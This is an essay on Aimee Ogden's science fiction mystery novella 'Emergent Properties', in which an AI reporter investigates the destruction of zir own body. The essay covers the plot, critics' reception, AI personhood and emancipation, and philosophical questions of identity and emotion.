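# Aimee Ogden's novella "Emergent Properties" and the personhood of its AI investigator

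## What the novella is and what happens in it

*Emergent Properties* is a science fiction mystery novella by the American writer Aimee Ogden, published by Tordotcom on July 25, 2023. Some have wrongly credited it to Wendy N. Wagner. The paperback is 128 pages long, and an unabridged audiobook of a little over three hours followed in November 2024, according to Audiobookstore's listing. The protagonist, Scorn, is an artificial intelligence who works as an investigative reporter and uses the pronouns ze, zem and zir. Scorn comes back online to find zir body destroyed and ten days of memory gone, and ze sets out to learn why.

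The bookseller Book and Mortar counts *Emergent Properties* as Ogden's third novella. The first two, *Local Star* (Interstellar Flight Press) and *Sun-Daughters, Sea-Daughters* (Tordotcom), were both published in 2021, and SF Encyclopedia's *Ogden, Aimee* (2023) describes both as space opera. *Sun-Daughters, Sea-Daughters* borrows openly from Hans Christian Andersen's "The Little Mermaid" and was a finalist for the Nebula Award. *Emergent Properties* is set on Earth and the Moon, and its family quarrel would be recognisable outside science fiction. Ogden published another novella, *Starstruck*, in June 2025.

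In the publisher's announcement on Reactor, Ogden, a former science teacher and software tester, recalled that she began imagining Scorn long before Covid-19. She wanted a future that was "hurting but not hopeless; bruised but not yet broken", in which a stubborn muckraking AI might make a difference. She also read from the book and discussed its making on the Tales from the Trunk podcast, in *Book Tour 30* (2023). She addresses the book's emotional subject more plainly in the dedication, which LibraryThing's page for *Emergent Properties* reproduces: "For anyone who's ever had a fraught parental relationship."

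### The world and the family

Corporations run Scorn's world. Kara Babcock writes in *Review of Emergent Properties*, on Kara.Reviews, that they replaced nation-states that failed. Tzer Island's *Emergent Properties by Aimee Ogden* (2023) gives a slightly different account, in which a world government still exists but has no power and does nothing to restrain the companies. People have settled the Moon, and some of them are campaigning for lunar self-rule. AIs are everywhere, mostly working for humans. Only a few, including Scorn, are emancipated, or legally independent of their makers.

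In the novella, a chassis is any physical body an AI occupies, such as a humanoid frame, a palm-sized spiderbot or an entire building. A mindfile is the stored data that make up an AI's mind. An AI can back up its mindfile and load it into another chassis.

Two women, whom Scorn calls Mum and Maman, built zem while they were a couple. They named zem Hopper and raised zem like a child, according to a *Wall Street Journal* review excerpted in Peter Tillman's (2024) Goodreads review of *Emergent Properties*. They intended zem for space exploration, but Scorn took a new name and went into journalism. The women have since divorced, each heads a powerful corporation, and Babcock describes their hostility as very public. Scorn also has a brother, MATt, an AI who runs a weather station on top of a tall building and likes the work.

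### The plot, in order

The book opens with machine text, which LibraryThing records as a long number followed by an address for Scorn's mind, with a timestamp field specifying the most recent backup. The story therefore begins with Scorn being restored from that backup, which is ten days old.

Scorn has no idea what story ze was chasing, but ze knows that something destroyed zem. According to Library Journal's *'Emergent Properties' by Aimee Ogden*, ze infers that a reporter who wakes up with ten days missing must have been on the trail of something juicy. Ze soon works out that the destruction happened on the Moon and, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Emergent Properties*, suspects a link to lunar autonomy. Both mothers, who are fighting again, try unsuccessfully to talk zem out of going back.

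Getting there is awkward because Scorn is short of bodies. Ze loads zirself into an old spiderbot, which Tzer Island describes as hard to kill but badly suited to a world where hands and height are useful. Ze refuses to ask zir mothers for a better chassis and, according to a LibraryThing reader, ends up more or less stuck in a worn-out second-hand one.

Ze then retraces zir own steps. The Goodreads reviewers PlotTrysts give the route as Rome, New York and the Moon. Publishers Weekly's review places the Italian stop on the original assignment, before the memory loss. Both can be right, since Scorn is following zir own earlier route. Part of the investigation takes place in a black box, a café-like place cut off from human monitoring where AIs meet. PlotTrysts found this first half slow.

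The second half is busier, because someone is trying to stop Scorn. Reading Reality's *Emergent Properties by Aimee Ogden* mentions drone attacks and EMPs (electromagnetic pulses, which disable electronics) on the way back to the Moon. A LibraryThing reader thought the attackers now meant to kill Scorn "for good" rather than just wreck a chassis.

On the Moon, Scorn learns the truth largely from the antagonist, who, according to the Goodreads reviewer BlurbGoesHere, explains the whole conspiracy just before trying to get rid of Scorn permanently. BlurbGoesHere adds that most of Scorn's own theories prove wrong. The conspiracy is a plan for war between corporations, which the publisher hints at with the phrase "brewing corporate warfare" in its cover announcement on Reactor. Only one reader, samuraibunny, identifies Mum as the culprit. In a StoryGraph review, samuraibunny asks why Mum was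 so interested in starting an "interCorp war" and complains that Ogden does not go into it enough.

That is weak evidence for the most important fact in the plot, but other accounts are consistent with it. Tillman describes the resolution as, roughly, the outcome of the two women's corporate fight, and thinks the better one won. The Reading Reality reviewer hints that Scorn's habit of putting off zir mothers eventually hurts zem, and that the story breaks in ways ze should have expected. The same reviewer says the companies earn more from war than from peace, and that somebody has been setting the Moon's independence movement against the AIs' campaign for autonomy when the two might have helped each other. Mum's own motive is less clear. These accounts also don't establish whether she gave the order to destroy her own creation, because BlurbGoesHere doesn't name the antagonist who makes the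 speech.

Scorn survives, and Tillman thinks MATt does too. Near the end, Scorn also decides that ze shouldn't try to be more human.

### Conflicting accounts of the destruction

Reviewers disagree about how Scorn lost zir body. According to Kirkus Reviews, a tram on the Moon ran zem over. BlurbGoesHere describes a transport crash on the Moon, with Scorn as one of several victims. A LibraryThing reader writes that Scorn was destroyed aboard a spaceship in transit. The first two accounts could easily describe the same lunar tram accident. The spaceship is harder to reconcile with them and is probably a misremembering. According to Tzer Island, the death might have been an accident, but Scorn doubts it.

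The missing backups matter more, because they bear on whether there was a second crime. The accounts divide like this:

| Account | What happened to the ten days |
|---|---|
| Publishers Weekly | Someone wiped them |
| Library Journal | Backups should exist, but all are gone |
| Kirkus Reviews | The last backup is missing |
| Tzer Island | Scorn evidently had no chance to make a backup |
| Lata, on Goodreads | "Nothing nefarious": Scorn was lax about backing up |

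Reading Reality also says that every backup vanished, but the same reviewer wrote the *Library Journal* review, so this should not count as independent confirmation. The claim cannot be literally true, because Scorn wakes up with a name, a profession and two exasperating parents, so at least one older copy survived. The sources disagree about whether a thief took a newer copy or Scorn never made one. Quirky Cat's Fat Stacks' *Review Emergent Properties by Aimee Ogden* (2023) says only that no backups exist from within the ten days, which is compatible with either account.

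Both camps may be describing the book accurately at different points in the story. Scorn could begin by suspecting theft and later have to admit to carelessness, and Scorn's theories do tend to be wrong. Lata is unusually definite about the carelessness, and a LibraryThing reader independently remembers that Scorn, like most humans, finds backing up a hassle. These accounts slightly favor carelessness, but only the full text could settle the question.

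The novella is almost certainly written in the third person, though reviewers disagree. Babcock praises Ogden for writing an AI in the first person, while enne, in a reader review of *Emergent Properties*, describes a third-person narrative that stays very close to Scorn's thoughts. Other readers' comments support enne's description. Several describe having to get used to "ze" and "zir" in the prose, and BlurbGoesHere at first took "Ze" for another character, which would be unlikely if the narrator said "I".

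### A detective who is also the victim

In *Emergent Properties*, Scorn "essentially investigates zir own death", as the StoryGraph reader mar puts it in a review. A LibraryThing reader wonders whether "murder mystery" is the right label when the victim begins the story by reloading from a backup.

Ogden keeps most of the conventions of detective fiction. enne sees noir pastiche in the novella, and it reminded the *Wall Street Journal*'s reviewer of Dashiell Hammett, who wrote *The Maltese Falcon*. The Goodreads reviewer Stefanie points out that the black box replaces the shady bar, and that Scorn enters chatrooms and filters them by topic instead of eavesdropping as a human detective would.

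Scorn is both the detective and the victim, so ze has to reconstruct zir own last days from the same kinds of evidence anyone else would have. Sources may remember interviews that ze does not. The novelist Meredith Katz (2023) points out on Goodreads that Scorn must find out whom ze has already talked to, and what those people know, without giving the investigation away.

*Review of Emergent Properties* (2026), by Shannon Blake Skelton in the Science Fiction Research Association's journal, *SFRA Review*, places the book among stories about investigators with damaged memories, such as the film *Memento* and Mur Lafferty's novel *Six Wakes*. Skelton thinks the device works because it rests on the question "Who am I?" I would narrow that question in Scorn's case, since ze has lost ten days of memory rather than a whole past.

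Ze knows who ze is and has to work out what ze would have done next. The trail then leads back to the family. If samuraibunny has the ending right, the reporter sets out to learn who destroyed zem and finds that one of the two people who made zem is at the centre of the story.

### How critics judged the mystery

The trade press liked the book. Tor Publishing Group lists starred reviews from *Publishers Weekly*, which called it a "twisty mystery", and *Library Journal*, which made it the science fiction and fantasy pick of the month for May 2023. *Kirkus Reviews* found it taut and tightly plotted, with a surprising and satisfying conclusion, and warned only that the steep learning curve at the start might put some readers off.

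Skelton disagrees about the tension. He argues that Scorn is "basically 'immortal'" because ze can keep uploading zir mindfile, so attacks on zem put very little at risk. He adds that readers learn too little about the humans to care whether they survive, and that the unmasking of the conspiracy is anticlimactic.

The first of these complaints goes too far. The plot depends on ten days of Scorn's life that restoration failed to bring back, and by the second half zir enemies are trying to do more permanent harm. A backup protects Scorn only up to the moment ze made it. The complaint about the humans is harder to answer, and readers with no stake in the argument about immortality share it. The Goodreads reviewer Lex, who loved the book, could not follow which corporation was doing what for whom, and samuraibunny wanted to know why Mum would want a war at all. Leaving the villain's motive vague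 is a flaw in a mystery, especially since the villain here is the detective's mother.

Readers differ on whether the solution is a surprise. Babcock found the culprit "fairly obvious" and the climax telegraphed early, but forgave both because the book is so short, and thought Ogden had prioritized a sympathetic protagonist over the puzzle. A LibraryThing reader noticed clues but did not guess the answer before the reveal. Tzer Island found the reveal a bit farfetched but still recommended the book.

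A more damaging objection to a detective story is that Scorn does too little of the detecting. The reviewer enne, who gave the book five stars, felt that too much happens to Scorn and too little happens because of what ze does. BlurbGoesHere, who did not recommend it, says that Scorn stumbles on the conspiracy by coincidence and seldom uses zir supposed gift for analysing data. Since an admirer and a detractor both noticed this fault, it is probably real. It is also awkward because Scorn's claim to independence rests on being good at this job.

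Ordinary readers have given the novella moderately positive ratings. It averages about 3.5 out of 5 across 990 ratings on a copy of its Goodreads page, and 3.46 on LibraryThing.

*Emergent Properties* seems to have won no awards and received no nominations. Its entry in Worlds Without End, a database that tracks science fiction prizes, has an empty awards field. Edelman (2025), introducing Ogden on his podcast in *Binge on burnt ends with Aimee Ogden*, listed her as a finalist for *Sun-Daughters, Sea-Daughters*, the novelette "What Any Dead Thing Wants" and the short story "A Flower Cannot Love the Hand", but did not mention *Emergent Properties*.

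## Scorn's purpose, legal freedom and the rights of other AIs

Mum and Maman built Scorn to do jobs in space that were too dangerous for humans, and they gave zem a way of learning suited to that work. Publishers Weekly quotes the book's description of Scorn's intelligence as "centered on a novelty-driven approach, cycles of explore-and-exploit learning". Both terms come from real research on learning, and this way of learning helps explain how a space explorer could become a reporter.

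### A drive toward novelty

In a paper on curiosity and creativity, Zhou and Bornstein (2024) define the explore–exploit trade-off as the choice between a familiar option of known value and an unfamiliar one of uncertain value. Suppose a rover has found a crater that yields 5 useful samples a day. A second, unvisited crater has a one-in-four chance of yielding 10 a day and otherwise yields nothing, and one visit will show which. With one day left, the rover should exploit the first crater, because the second is worth only 2.5 samples on average. With ten days left, it should explore. If it tries the second crater once and returns to the first after a failure, it will collect 58.75 samples on average, compared with 50 if it stays at the first crater.

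A novelty-driven learner has a further reason to explore, because its designers give it an internal reward for encountering something unfamiliar. The reward shrinks as the thing becomes familiar. Suppose the rover gets a bonus worth 6 samples for a place it has never seen and 1 for a place it knows well. With the bonus included, the new crater scores 8.5 on the last day and the old one 6, so the rover goes to the new crater even though it has no time left to use what it finds.

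That is a sensible way to build a space probe, since nobody can list in advance everything worth noticing on a distant moon. But the bonus isn't limited to moons. According to a line that Skelton quotes, human society, with its "secrets and subtleties", offered Scorn more that was new than Jupiter's unvisited moons did. This is plausible, since people keep producing new secrets and a moon changes little after it is mapped. On Litsy, a social network for readers, Robotswithpersonality likened Scorn's change of career to a Mars rover messaging NASA, "I'm bored, can you come pick me up?" The change is smaller than it looks if Scorn's original purpose was data collection, as the Goodreads reviewer Lilibet Bombshell describes it.

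Ogden probably didn't intend a lesson in machine learning, and a reader can skip the jargon without losing the plot, but the jargon does put Scorn's disobedience in a different light. Mum and Maman specified a drive and assumed they knew what would satisfy it, so ze hasn't malfunctioned by disobeying them.

### Choosing a name, a job and a set of pronouns

Meredith Katz points out that Scorn has chosen zir own pronouns, a new name and a new role, and is struggling to get the people who matter to zem to recognise them. Zir mothers are slow to do so. According to enne, they still "deadname" zem, a term that comes mainly from trans people's experience and means calling someone by a name they have given up.

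Tzer Island finds the pronouns unremarkable, reasoning that an AI has no use for gender and so might as well have a genderless pronoun. But Katz noticed that other AIs in the book use other pronouns, including gendered ones. Being an AI therefore doesn't determine a character's pronoun, and readers learn something about Scorn in particular from "ze".

A LibraryThing reader says that Scorn gave up the space-going chassis that made zir parents proud for a humbler one that let zir travel unnoticed in zir new career. Ze also refuses to let the mothers pay for a better body when ze badly needs one. But ze still wants their approval, and ze is chasing the story partly to prove to them that journalism is a real job. Cailin, on Goodreads, thought the ending fit poorly with a story about managing without parental help or validation. Plenty of human adults turn down their parents' money but still hope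 for their praise, so the inconsistency may be Scorn's rather than Ogden's. Scorn can also want approval and still be independent, as long as ze doesn't wait for it before acting.

Several readers connect this with trans experience. enne "wouldn't go so far as to call this a trans story" but finds hints of one in the changed name, the deadnaming and the parents' disappointment at who their child has become. Chantaal and Shannon Miz see a political parallel between the AIs' fight for recognition and the current fight over the rights of trans people, or of LGBTQ people generally.

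Skelton objects that the pronouns call attention to Scorn's non-binary identity and that Ogden then does little with it. This seems fair, and enne, who loved the book, agrees that it "is not really about gender". If some AIs have genders and others don't, a reader might reasonably want to know what gender means to a mind that can move into a building, and no reviewer reports an answer. The objection weakens the family parallel less than the political one, because the family parallel depends only on how the mothers treat Scorn's choices.

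### MATt and the job he was built to like

Scorn's brother MATt, by contrast, does the work his makers intended. He watches the weather and enjoys it. Tina, a reviewer on Goodreads, finds him adorable but worries about programming an AI to enjoy its task. If makers can and should do this, would a robot janitor be fulfilled, and could someone build a soldier who enjoys killing?

MATt's contentment can be his own even though someone else put it there. Someone else also gave Scorn an appetite for novelty, and readers don't take zem for a slave to curiosity. Humans don't choose their first desires either.

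It seems more useful to ask what would happen if MATt stopped liking his weather job. If he could notice the change, say so and take up other work, and nobody would edit the liking back in, then his fondness for the job is something like a temperament, and he is as free as a person who happens to love the family trade. Otherwise, the liking keeps him confined to it. The reviews don't say which is true, or whether MATt is emancipated at all.

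Two concerns remain. Scorn's drive left zem a wide choice of careers, but MATt's seems to point to a single job, and a maker who profits from that job has an incentive to make the preference narrow and hard to revise. Tina's soldier raises a separate problem, since a worker can enjoy work that no one should be doing.

Ogden doesn't seem to present MATt as a dupe. When the siblings part, one says "Go bravely" and the other answers "And you stay bravely," which treats staying as something a person can do well. The StoryGraph reader tjwallace04 was nearly in tears at this exchange.

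### What emancipation gives Scorn, and what other AIs lack

The book calls Scorn "an independently operating robot unregistered to any other sentient entity", in a phrase that Publishers Weekly quotes. The phrase implies that an ordinary AI is registered to somebody, as a car is. The difference matters in practice when both of Scorn's mothers try to talk Scorn out of returning to the Moon, since an owner wouldn't have to persuade Scorn.

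The word "emancipated" can describe a slave freed by an owner or a minor released from parental control by a court, and Scorn's situation resembles both. Lilibet Bombshell writes that Scorn's mothers emancipated zem at the age of seven. If that is right, Scorn first became free because the people who owned zem chose to allow it. A reviewer on NetGalley, a site that supplies advance copies, calls zem an "emancipated minor".

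A legal right would work differently. Hubbard (2011), in *Do Androids Dream?*, considered what the law should do if an artifact such as a large computer system asked for treatment as a person rather than as property. Under Hubbard's test, it should get legal personhood if it can do three things:

- interact with its environment and engage in complex thought and communication;
- think of itself as a self and care about carrying out a plan for its own life;
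- live in a community with other persons, based at least on mutual self-interest.

Scorn would pass the test easily. MATt probably would too, unless an AI must devise its life plan itself. The test depends only on what the artifact can do, so it would cover every AI with the same abilities, whoever built it.

Many of the novella's other AIs, most of whom are still servants, are essentially knockoffs of the process that created Scorn, according to Kirkus Reviews. They may not all be zir equals. Babcock says that most AI in this world isn't particularly powerful, and that being an exception makes Scorn lonely. But Sofia, on Goodreads, notes that Scorn regards AIs at every level of sentience as people. If even a few of the copies think as ze does, the difference between them and Scorn is that they are owned.

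Human supervision is another burden. The black box, where AIs meet unmonitored, would be pointless if humans weren't monitoring them everywhere else. Skelton compares the conversation there to a Reddit for AIs, and Chantaal says it may turn to autonomy in ways that would make humans nervous. AIs also socialize there, and the AI who runs the bar, and arguably is the bar, may be interested in Scorn. Tina suggests that AIs want company like this because a social species designed them.

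In public, everyone has an "Aura", a coloured display that reflects their actions, intelligence and behaviour. Its hue changes as others add or subtract points. Humans and AIs both have one, but the scores can only be as fair as the people awarding the points, and some of them despise AIs. Skelton quotes the insults "overgrown toaster" and "Commodore 64 of a security bot" (a reference to a 1980s home computer), and complains that such old references break the illusion of a future world. The insults do show that emancipation hasn't brought AIs respect. Robotswithpersonality wanted far more about the Auras and the black box, which take up only a small part of the story.

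### Two campaigns with the same opponent

According to enne, AI rights and lunar autonomy are the big political issues of Scorn's day. Lilibet Bombshell describes both the AI and lunar communities as seeking autonomy from the corporations that run Earth. Reading Reality says the corporations play them off against each other for profit, though the two communities look like natural allies.

The reviews don't explain how this is done, but the interests involved suggest a way. A Moon settlement depends on dangerous work that AIs can do more safely than humans. A corporation could tell the settlers that free AIs would leave them without labour, and tell the AIs that independent settlers would be harsher masters than the companies. The two campaigns would then work against each other. A LibraryThing reader describes Scorn's story as one about "corruption and violence against AIs on the moon". If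 AIs were being attacked there, the settlers would be easy to blame, whoever was responsible.

The Goodreads reviewer Nicole thought Ogden was using the relations between humans and AIs to point at humanity's "other colonizer tendencies". The comparison also fits the Moon, because in both cases someone on Earth paid to create something, expects a return on it, and is dismayed that it has views of its own.

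### Why make a servant sentient?

A NetGalley reviewer reports that Scorn can't help asking why anyone would make their servants sentient. The reviewer thinks nobody should: "If they're sentient, they can't be servants – or rather, they can't be slaves."

The story suggests one reason why people might still build AIs that mind being servants. Mum and Maman wanted a machine that could cope with the unforeseen, and they got a person. Other builders then copied the method, presumably because it worked. On this account, nobody intended to build servants who would mind. Sentience came with the flexible intelligence that buyers wanted, and admitting it would have been expensive.

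Annalee Newitz offers a less innocent explanation in *robots are obsessed with 1990s web aesthetics*, which is about the questions people ask about real AI, not Ogden's book. Newitz sees those questions as reflecting an ownership class that wants to control labourers violently and also to receive their endless care. An appliance can carry out orders but can't care about the person who gives them, so an owner who wants to be cared for has a motive to want a servant with feelings. The owner also has a motive to deny that those feelings entitle the servant to anything.

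Both explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies. Engineers might learn to leave sentience out if it is a by-product, but if owners want it, they will keep paying for it. The reviewer's rule also comes too late for the AIs who already exist, and it is hard to apply to MATt. He is sentient and does the job he was made for, and whether he is a servant or a slave depends on whether he could stop doing it.

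### The objection from privilege

Some readers think Scorn is a poor spokesperson for any of this. A NetGalley reviewer dismisses zem as a "spoiled rich kid" rebelling during a divorce. On Goodreads, aster finds the criticism of corporations feeble when the hero is fine with zir parents owning the two largest and remains sympathetic to them. Quirky Cat's Fat Stacks, a much friendlier review, finds it odd that someone who lives under corporate rule is so naive about it.

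Cailin makes the most serious version of the complaint. The book refers several times to AIs replacing human workers, and it includes climate refugees whom companies have refused to hire for the sake of profit. In Cailin's reading, the book portrays these refugees as horrible bigots because they are prejudiced against AIs. Very powerful people who share responsibility for the inequality developed Scorn, and ze never seems to acknowledge the advantages this gave zem. Cailin, writing in February 2023, mentions the threat that ChatGPT then seemed to pose to entry-level jobs.

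Part of this criticism doesn't fit the plot. Scorn turns down zir parents' money and makes do with a worn-out body. Zir investigation also leads to zir own family, as samuraibunny notes. Another reader, cycads and ferns, writes on Goodreads that Scorn learns why someone deactivated zem by piecing together Mum's corporate dealings. It is hard to call Scorn "fine" with corporate power when zir investigation exposes a parent's. Even the naivety makes some sense, since a child of two chief executives might well grow up thinking of corporate power as a family matter.

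None of this removes Scorn's advantages. Ze can refuse a rescue only because someone is offering one, and no servant AI has a mother who could print it a new chassis. Zir legal freedom and unusually capable mind came from zir two mothers. The novella is about making one's own way, and it could have let Scorn notice this.

The displaced workers are a bigger missed opportunity, because the novella already contains a better account of them. Most of the AIs who took their jobs are servants, so the savings presumably go to the owners. The unemployed refugees and the unfree AIs have a grievance against the same companies, as do the lunar settlers and the AIs. tjwallace04 notes that the rich live near the poles while the poor are stuck near the equator, so Ogden has clearly thought about who suffers from the damage. If Cailin's description is accurate, Ogden lets Scorn see that corporations have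 turned the lunar settlers against the AIs, but never has zem ask who benefits from the refugees' hatred of robots.

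## Scorn's bodies, memory and emotions, and the refusal to be human

Scorn can outlive a body because zir mind is a file. No single reader explains the whole process, but their descriptions fit together roughly like this:

1. Scorn works in a chassis and gathers new memories there.
2. Ze saves zir mindfile to what Skelton describes as a massive, shared data cloud. Ze can also stash copies in other safe places, according to a LibraryThing reader.
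3. If something destroys the chassis, a saved copy starts up. The *Wall Street Journal*'s reviewer quotes the novella's phrase for this, "activates in the cloud".
4. The restored mind downloads itself into whatever chassis it can get, and carries on from the moment of the backup.

It is unclear where Scorn's mind runs between backups. Skelton puts Scorn's consciousness in the cloud along with the mindfile. If that were true, the accident on the Moon should have destroyed Scorn's body but no memories, unless someone also erased the ten days from the cloud. It seems more likely that Scorn's mind runs in the chassis between backups, since Kirkus Reviews describes zem downloading zirself from one body to another. Scorn is suspicious either way. The Goodreads reader cycads and ferns quotes zir reaction: "A subsurf accident. And now a lost backup, too?"

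### What each body is good for

The LibraryThing reader adds that an AI with enough money can save the fare to the Moon by having a new chassis printed on arrival. Scorn won't take zir mothers' money, so ze has to use what ze can find.

Scorn starts in the little spiderbot, which is tough but short and has no hands. Chantaal, on Goodreads, says Scorn feels most comfortable in a spider-like body, though ze spends most of the story in humanoid ones. A NetGalley reviewer says the humanoid chassis ze ends up with is outdated and has limited senses. In a passage that Kim quotes on Goodreads, Scorn falls into "a tangle of semifunctional limbs". Scorn needs a human shape because humans built the places where ze has to work, but ze doesn't seem to feel more like zirself in it.

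Other AIs live in buildings, and Skelton mentions that even a kiosk can house one. A chassis like that gives an AI a settled place in the world but prevents it from moving around, so it suits a weather station better than a reporter.

Characters in two older novels also use more than one body. In Richard K. Morgan's *Altered Carbon*, which Skelton brings up, people's minds move between human bodies called sleeves. In John Scalzi's *Lock In*, people paralysed by a disease use robot bodies called threeps. The Reading Reality reviewer thinks Scorn goes well beyond the threeps, because ze uses bodies without being attached to any of them. A threep's operator still has a human body and dies if that body dies, whereas Scorn has no original body to return to.

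### Did anyone die?

According to cycads and ferns, Scorn has lost more than 900,000 seconds of data, which is more than ten days. The restored Scorn remembers what happened before the last surviving backup, but ze remembers nothing between that backup and the accident, when another Scorn was presumably interviewing people on the Moon.

Philosophers have long argued over cases like this, and two of their theories fit Scorn well. This is an interpretation, since no reader reports that Ogden argues for either theory in the book.

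In a chapter on identity added to the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694), John Locke defined a person as a thinking being that "can consider itself as itself" at different times and places. He held that a person extends as far back as that consciousness does. He imagined a prince's consciousness, with all its memories, entering a cobbler's body, and concluded that the result would be the same person as the prince. On this view, changing chassis would not make Scorn a different person.

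The missing days are a harder case. Locke also held that someone who permanently loses the memory of part of his life is the same man as the one who did the forgotten things, but a different person. By that standard, the restored Scorn isn't the person who was on the Moon on day 5.

This leads to a contradiction. The Scorn of day 5 and the restored Scorn both remember day 0, so each is the same person as the Scorn of day 0. They must then be the same person as each other, but by Locke's test they aren't. Thomas Reid made a closely related objection in 1785, about an old general who remembers being a young officer but has forgotten being the boy whom the officer remembered.

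Locke's view also has an awkward practical result. He thought "person" was a forensic term, used to settle who is responsible for what. If Scorn had promised on day 5 to keep a source's name secret, then on a strict reading of Locke, the restored Scorn never made that promise. The source would surely disagree, and a reporter who sided with Locke would soon lose sources.

Derek Parfit's account in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) handles the case better. Parfit counted other links besides memory, such as the link between an intention and the later act that carries it out, or the persistence of a belief or character trait. He defined psychological continuity as overlapping chains in which each step has enough of these links. The general is continuous with the boy because the officer connects them. But no forward chain connects the Scorn of day 5 to the restored Scorn. Two chains start from the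 backup on day 0, and the one that includes day 5 stops on day 10.

Parfit discussed a very similar case in humans. Certain sleeping pills leave a person awake for an hour but wipe out memory of the second half of it. During that half hour, the person is continuous with the past but not with whoever wakes up in the morning. Parfit called this being on a psychological branch-line. Scorn's branch-line lasted ten days and ended in a crash.

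Parfit argued that dying on the branch-line, while a replica lives on, is about as good as ordinary survival. He also argued that once we know how much of a person's psychology continues, there may be no further fact about whether that person "really" survived. Nearly all of Scorn's psychology continues. If Lilibet Bombshell is right that zir mothers emancipated zem at seven, the ten lost days are less than half of one percent of zir life so far.

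Those days may have mattered more than their number suggests, though. If Scorn had learned by day 9 that zir own mother was involved, ze had already been through the shock and perhaps decided what to do about it. The restored Scorn remembers none of this and has to go through it again. "Murder" seems too strong a word for what happened on the Moon, because almost everything that made Scorn who ze was survived. But more than a machine was destroyed, since some of what that Scorn had learned and felt was not passed on to the restored one.

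If two of Scorn's stashed copies started up at once, each would remember being Scorn and could claim zir name and emancipation. On Parfit's view, they couldn't both be the original, since there are two of them, but each would have what matters in survival. That might comfort the copies, but a court would still have to decide how many independent AIs there were. cycads and ferns describes Scorn as immortal, with many future iterations whose qualities will be diverse and hard to predict, so the book seems to include the idea of successors who turn out differently. No reader describes two Scorns active at the same time.

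### How much danger is Scorn in?

Parfit's view might seem to support Skelton's complaint that Scorn is practically immortal, since a reader would have little reason to worry if dying with a good backup is about as good as surviving.

However, Skelton also says someone wiped the mindfile, and a person with access to the backups can do Scorn far more harm than one with access to a tram.

Scorn's enemies may not need to kill zem permanently. They want to stop a story, and the evidence for it was in the ten days of memory ze lost. It suits them if ze wakes up healthy with no idea what ze was working on, provided ze doesn't start again. Their mistake was to leave a gap that Scorn is too curious to ignore.

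Skelton is more convincing about how the novella feels to read. Chantaal admits to not caring who had tried to kill Scorn, and Tina, also on Goodreads, felt that the stakes weren't high. But Tina thinks this is because readers don't get enough time with Scorn before the mission starts. That seems the better explanation, because readers never meet the Scorn who was destroyed. They start where the restored Scorn does, and remember no more of the missing ten days than ze does. A few pages from day 5 would have let them feel the loss, but would also have given away much of the mystery.

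### Emotions with controls

Scorn can edit zir own personality. One NetGalley reviewer says that Scorn can turn zir emotions up, down or off, and that this differs from being polite while angry because Scorn adjusts the actual code. Babcock notes that Scorn sometimes locks zir sarcasm subroutines behind a time delay to make zirself less sarcastic for a set period.

The timer is a good detail because a plain off switch wouldn't work. If someone irritated Scorn enough, ze would just switch the sarcasm back on. With the timer, ze takes that choice away from zir later self, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens. Humans do clumsier versions of this when they leave a phone in another room or ask a friend to hold their car keys.

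The timer also limits how much Scorn changes zirself, because zir old character returns when the lock expires. Parfit's links include character traits as well as memories, so an AI that deleted its temper, then its loyalties, then its curiosity could end up only weakly connected to the mind that began the editing, even with every memory intact.

Tzer Island says that Scorn's software lets zem simulate emotional responses, but that authentic emotions might be emerging on their own. An emotion could count as authentic if it affects what Scorn wants and does when nobody is watching, rather than being only a display to make conversation with humans easier. By that test, the sarcasm lock suggests something real, since a habit purely for show wouldn't need to be restrained. So does Scorn's refusal to ask zir mothers for help, which looks like pride and leaves zem without a decent body.

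Being able to switch off a feeling doesn't show that the feeling is fake. People dull their anxiety with pills and their grief with drink, and nobody concludes that either was fake. A better objection to the claim that Scorn has feelings is that all this evidence concerns behaviour. A program could restrain itself and act proudly without feeling anything, so the lock and the proud behaviour don't prove that Scorn feels.

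Readers disagreed about how emotional Scorn seems. One NetGalley reviewer found zem a bit too emotive. A LibraryThing reader had trouble telling what Scorn was feeling, or at times whether ze was feeling anything, and so couldn't sympathise even when awful things happened to zem. Scorn's emotional controls may explain some of this disagreement, since ze turns down feelings that get in the way and so sometimes seems cold when a reader expects distress.

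### How human does Scorn seem?

Several readers admired Scorn for being unlike a human. Lex was delighted that ze "wasn't just a human in robot clothes" and was as comfortable in a hand-sized, many-legged body as in a humanoid one. Babcock thinks Ogden took care to show how a different body and way of processing stimuli would change how Scorn thinks and acts. Meg, on Goodreads, enjoyed how Scorn and the other AIs talk to one another in code, hashtags and emojis.

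A NetGalley reviewer disagrees with nearly all of this, complaining that Scorn says humans are gross but "never does anything other than behave as a human". Scorn feels to the reviewer like a spoiled young woman whose thoughts never stray far from how events are making zem feel. The reviewer compares the trip to the Moon to a long bus ride to a giant mall. The reviewer grants that changing bodies is different, but sees no data mining, number crunching or hacking, and no triumph of logic over emotion.

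"Never" is an exaggeration, since Scorn rewrites zir own personality in the middle of a working day. But the critic is right about Scorn's motives and methods, which admirers tend to pass over. They mostly praise zir equipment, meaning zir bodies, switches and channels of communication. Scorn wants zir parents' respect, resents their advice and tries to make a name in zir profession, and a human daughter could do all of that. The critic concedes that the complaint partly comes down to having wanted a different story.

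Scorn has good reason to have human motives, since two humans built zem and raised zem as their child. It would be odder if ze showed no trace of them. Zir human methods are harder to excuse, and BlurbGoesHere also regretted the lack of data analysis.

The comparison with Murderbot sharpens this argument because so many readers expected another Murderbot. The narrator of Martha Wells's series *The Murderbot Diaries*, Murderbot is a security robot built partly from human tissue, and it has secretly hacked the module that forced it to obey. Tordotcom pitched *Emergent Properties* to Wells's fans from the first announcement. The Litsy reader sebrittainclark understands the comparison, since neither character wants to be human and both defy the purpose they were built for, but thinks they are very different protagonists.

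The biggest difference between Scorn and Murderbot is family. Murderbot came from a company, and no parent is hurt when it declines to be a person in the human sense. Scorn's mothers hoped ze would aspire to be human, according to the Reading Reality reviewer, so zir refusal is partly a rejection of them. Scorn is also much more in tune with zir emotions, enne adds, and can adjust them, while Murderbot would mostly prefer not to have any. John Rennie, a Goodreads reader who loved both, calls Scorn an innocent and says that Murderbot isn't.

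### Why Scorn refuses

The argument about being human culminates in a speech quoted in cycads and ferns. The speaker tells Scorn that only an intelligence with an "emotionalacrum" that had matured in a body could have reached the conclusion ze did. The word seems to combine "emotion" and "simulacrum", so it presumably means the simulated emotions that Scorn's makers installed. The speaker says the emotionalacrum gave rise to "emergent properties we could never have planned for".

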